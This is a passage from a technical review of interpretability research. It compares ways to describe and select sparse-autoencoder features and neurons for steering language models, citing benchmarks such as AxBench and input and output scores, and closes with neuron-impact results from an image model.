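| One short template | 72.7% | 88.5% |

The excerpts were better evidence for a first description, which is expected if some features depend on context. After DAFI ran its own tests, the difference was only 3 points. For one feature, the template method processed 0.59 million token positions, compared with 4.72 million for the corpus. But a single pass over the corpus covers all the features in an SAE, so the template method saves computation only when describing a few features.

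Short inputs can also activate features that a corpus does not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested SAE features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that nothing in its corpus activated them. A token table from that corpus would contain only zeros for these features. For each feature, they generated 150 sentences from its output descriptions and assembled 1,450 more sequences from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. For 62 percent of the dead residual-stream features and 9 percent of the feed-forward ones, at least one of these inputs activated the feature. In 73 percent of the successful cases, the input was just the beginning-of-sequence marker and one token.

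So a feature's effect on the model's output can give clues about what activates it, at least for features in the residual stream. But some of these activations may have little to do with ordinary text, since models often behave unusually at the very start of a sequence.

### Choosing a feature by its label or by its activation

Most people who steer a model start with a concept and need to find a unit for it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing an SAE feature for each of 500 concepts. The first uses the feature whose published label is the concept. The second uses the feature whose activation best separates 72 texts that contain the concept from 72 that don't, as measured by AUROC. The second method closely resembles ranking neurons by token correlation, but with whole texts instead of tokens.

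Wu and colleagues tested detection on new texts, including difficult ones that use a related word in another sense. To test steering, they had the model answer ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. They combined the three ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

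| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by activation | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Features chosen by activation were far better at detecting concepts than those chosen by the other method, but they didn't steer better. When the two methods were compared on the same concept, features chosen by activation steered better in 48.8 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half. The detection scores differ so much that the two methods must often have chosen different features, yet on average those features steered equally badly.

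In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, token correlation beat GPT-4's explanations by a wide margin in the causal test. One difference is that the AxBench concepts are themselves feature labels, so a feature with the right label always exists. Huang and colleagues had to search for explanations that mentioned a broad concept such as plurals, and sometimes found only a few per layer. Both SAE methods also scored close to the bottom of the AxBench scale, so a difference between them would be hard to detect.

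The word-count baseline learns from the training texts which words go with a concept, without using anything inside the model. It detected concepts about as well as the best-activating feature, so good detection here may require little more than recognising words.

The difference of means and the linear probe give further evidence that good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. Both methods use a direction in the residual stream instead of a single feature. They were equally good at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar pattern in multilingual BERT, where a simple comparison of averages usually changed the model's output more than probes did.

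Wu and colleagues blame the poor SAE results partly on the labels, which tend to describe tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) support this in *Steering LLMs?*. They selected and labelled features with a supervised method and got steering scores close to those of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 in the original benchmark. The SAE already contained features that steer well, but the original labels and selection method had not found the best ones.

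### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer another explanation for the weak results, which is that many SAE features mainly register what is in the input. They start with the 20 tokens that rank highest in a feature's vocabulary projection, $L$. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens, $T$, that are also in this list:

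$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they raise the feature's activation after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token from $L$ that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \;-\; \left(1 - \frac{r_0}{|V|}\right)p_0$$

where $r_0$ and $p_0$ are the corresponding values without steering. The second term is usually close to zero after a neutral prompt, so one run of the model per feature is enough.

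Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 features in each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Very few features scored high on both.

A feature in layer 8 fires on "primary", and its vocabulary projection also consists of forms of "primary", which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering it has no clear effect at low and medium strengths, and at high strength the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its projection consists of forms of "hair", and steering it at a suitable strength makes the model write a fluent sentence about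 a girl's hair.

Raising an early feature can therefore have much the same effect as inserting the token that activates it. This helps reconcile the steering results with those from GPT-2 XL. The swaps in the first layer may have worked because they changed which token the model registered, but raising the same neurons wouldn't necessarily make the model output that token. Token correlation could therefore work well for finding neurons for the swap but poorly for finding neurons to steer.

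The "primary" feature also shows a weakness of vocabulary projection. Its list of promoted tokens contains "primary", but the model writes "school", because later layers process the signal before it reaches the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that descriptions from vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers.

A low input score means only that the tokens that fire the feature differ from those in its projection. A token table could still predict the feature well. For example, a feature that always fires on "cat" and promotes "cute" would have an input score of zero, although a token table would predict it perfectly.

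### Filtering out features that don't steer

Arad and colleagues first measured steering by counting how often the generated text contained tokens from $L$. The average count per text was about 0.5–0.6 with all features, and rose to 1.1–1.4 with only the features whose output score was at least 0.9. Removing features at random made no real difference. But this test is partly circular, because the output score also measures how much steering promotes the tokens in $L$.

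AxBench is a more independent test, since its ratings depend on the concept and not on $L$. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from two layers of the 9B model:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true only relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues had reported, 0.191 and 0.140. When Arad and colleagues tested unfiltered features themselves, the scores were already much higher, and the strictest filter raised them by 86 percent in layer 20 and 21 percent in layer 31.

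The filter also discards some concepts. The filtered scores average only the features that remain, while the scores of competing methods cover every concept, including those that are hard to steer. Someone who wants to steer a particular concept may find that the filter has removed its only feature.

Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result for the output score on layer 20 of the 2B model. They varied the share of features each filter kept and compared how the average steering score changed. A filter that used DAFI's descriptions did 23 percent better than no filter and 30.5 percent better than the output score. By these figures, filtering by output score was about 6 percent worse than not filtering. This suggests that the benefit of the output score varies between models and layers, though it isn't a failed replication, because Arad and colleagues used a different model for AxBench.

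Other work casts doubt on choosing features by activation. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested ranking features by the statistical relation between their activation and the model's behaviour, across several tasks and steering methods. The top-ranked features were consistently not the best set to steer with. An SAE may split one concept among several features, and the paper found that features similar to a probe's direction for the concept were often about equally effective for steering. A ranking that scores each feature separately can miss some of these features.

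High scores for written explanations aren't a reliable guide to steering either. Arad and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that scores for explanations of activating text correlate weakly and negatively with how well the explanations describe a feature's causal effect. The study of semantic regexes tested this relationship directly with a steering score, and there too the wording that looked more precise did worse.

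### Neurons that steer as their tokens suggest

Sometimes the tokens that activate a neuron do describe its effect. *TopK Language Models* reports experiments on small models whose architecture is modified to keep only the 64 largest values in a layer's output and set the rest to zero. The "neurons" are these output values, so they are in the residual stream, not in the middle of a feed-forward block.

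The researchers picked neurons that respond to tokens with similar meanings. They looked at the tokens with the highest average activation and labeled each neuron by hand, without explanations written by a language model. The labels included "work", "number", "history" and "science". The researchers then added a constant between 5 and 30 to one neuron's activation at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time,".

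Raising the "science" neuron produced a story about scientists trying to understand how the world was changing. Raising the "history" neuron produced text about what the Romans and Greeks called people. The "number" neuron also had the expected effect, but the text broke down into a string of number words such as "five" and "fourteen". The sample for "work" is less convincing. It begins with people at a power plant and then becomes repetitive text about engines, so a reader who didn't know the label might have guessed "machinery".

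These are a few showcase examples, and the paper doesn't report how many neurons failed to steer as labelled. The architecture may also have helped steering work. The same position in the residual stream responded to "work" in nearly every layer, so a neuron's value can carry the same meaning from the input to near the output. A feed-forward neuron in an ordinary model has separate input and output weights, so there is less reason to expect its activating tokens to match its effect.

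### The neuron described by the word "is"

Arora and colleagues studied a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that was automatically described as responding to the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals. They call it a "say a capital" neuron. They asked the model 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, and multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, changing this neuron alone was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

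A neuron that fires on the "is" in "The capital of Texas is" probably helps to produce the next word. A list of activating tokens would put "is" near the top, which reveals almost nothing about this role. A token table would probably give "is" only a small value, because it averages over all uses of the word, and few of them come just before a state capital. The written description does much better because it includes the context, but the reader still has to infer the neuron's effect on the next word.

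In this example, the written explanation adds information to the token table, although Arora and colleagues found the neuron with their gradient method rather than by searching the descriptions.

### Weak activations and their share of the effect

Steering usually sets a unit near or above its highest normal activation, and most explanations come from the same end of the range. The experiments of Oikarinen and Weng on the image model ResNet-50 show how little of a neuron's effect this can cover. They define a neuron's impact $I$ on an image as the average of the changes in accuracy and loss (as shares of the model's total) that result from zeroing the neuron. With the images sorted from the highest activation to the lowest, the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of a set of $n$ images is

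$$\text{TI}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta n} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |I(x_j)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, any given share of the images would account for the same share of a neuron's impact. One explanation method for image models uses only the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, or 0.03 percent of the test set. These accounted for 0.26 percent of the neuron's impact on average. Each mattered nearly nine times as much as the average image, but there were so few that an explanation could fit all 15 and still miss almost everything the neuron does. Impact was more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10 percent of images accounted for 39 percent of it, compared with 12 percent in the first layer.

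A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An explanation based on the images that activate it most would mention only snow, and fixing the neuron at its maximum would be a poor test of its effect on pictures of dogs.
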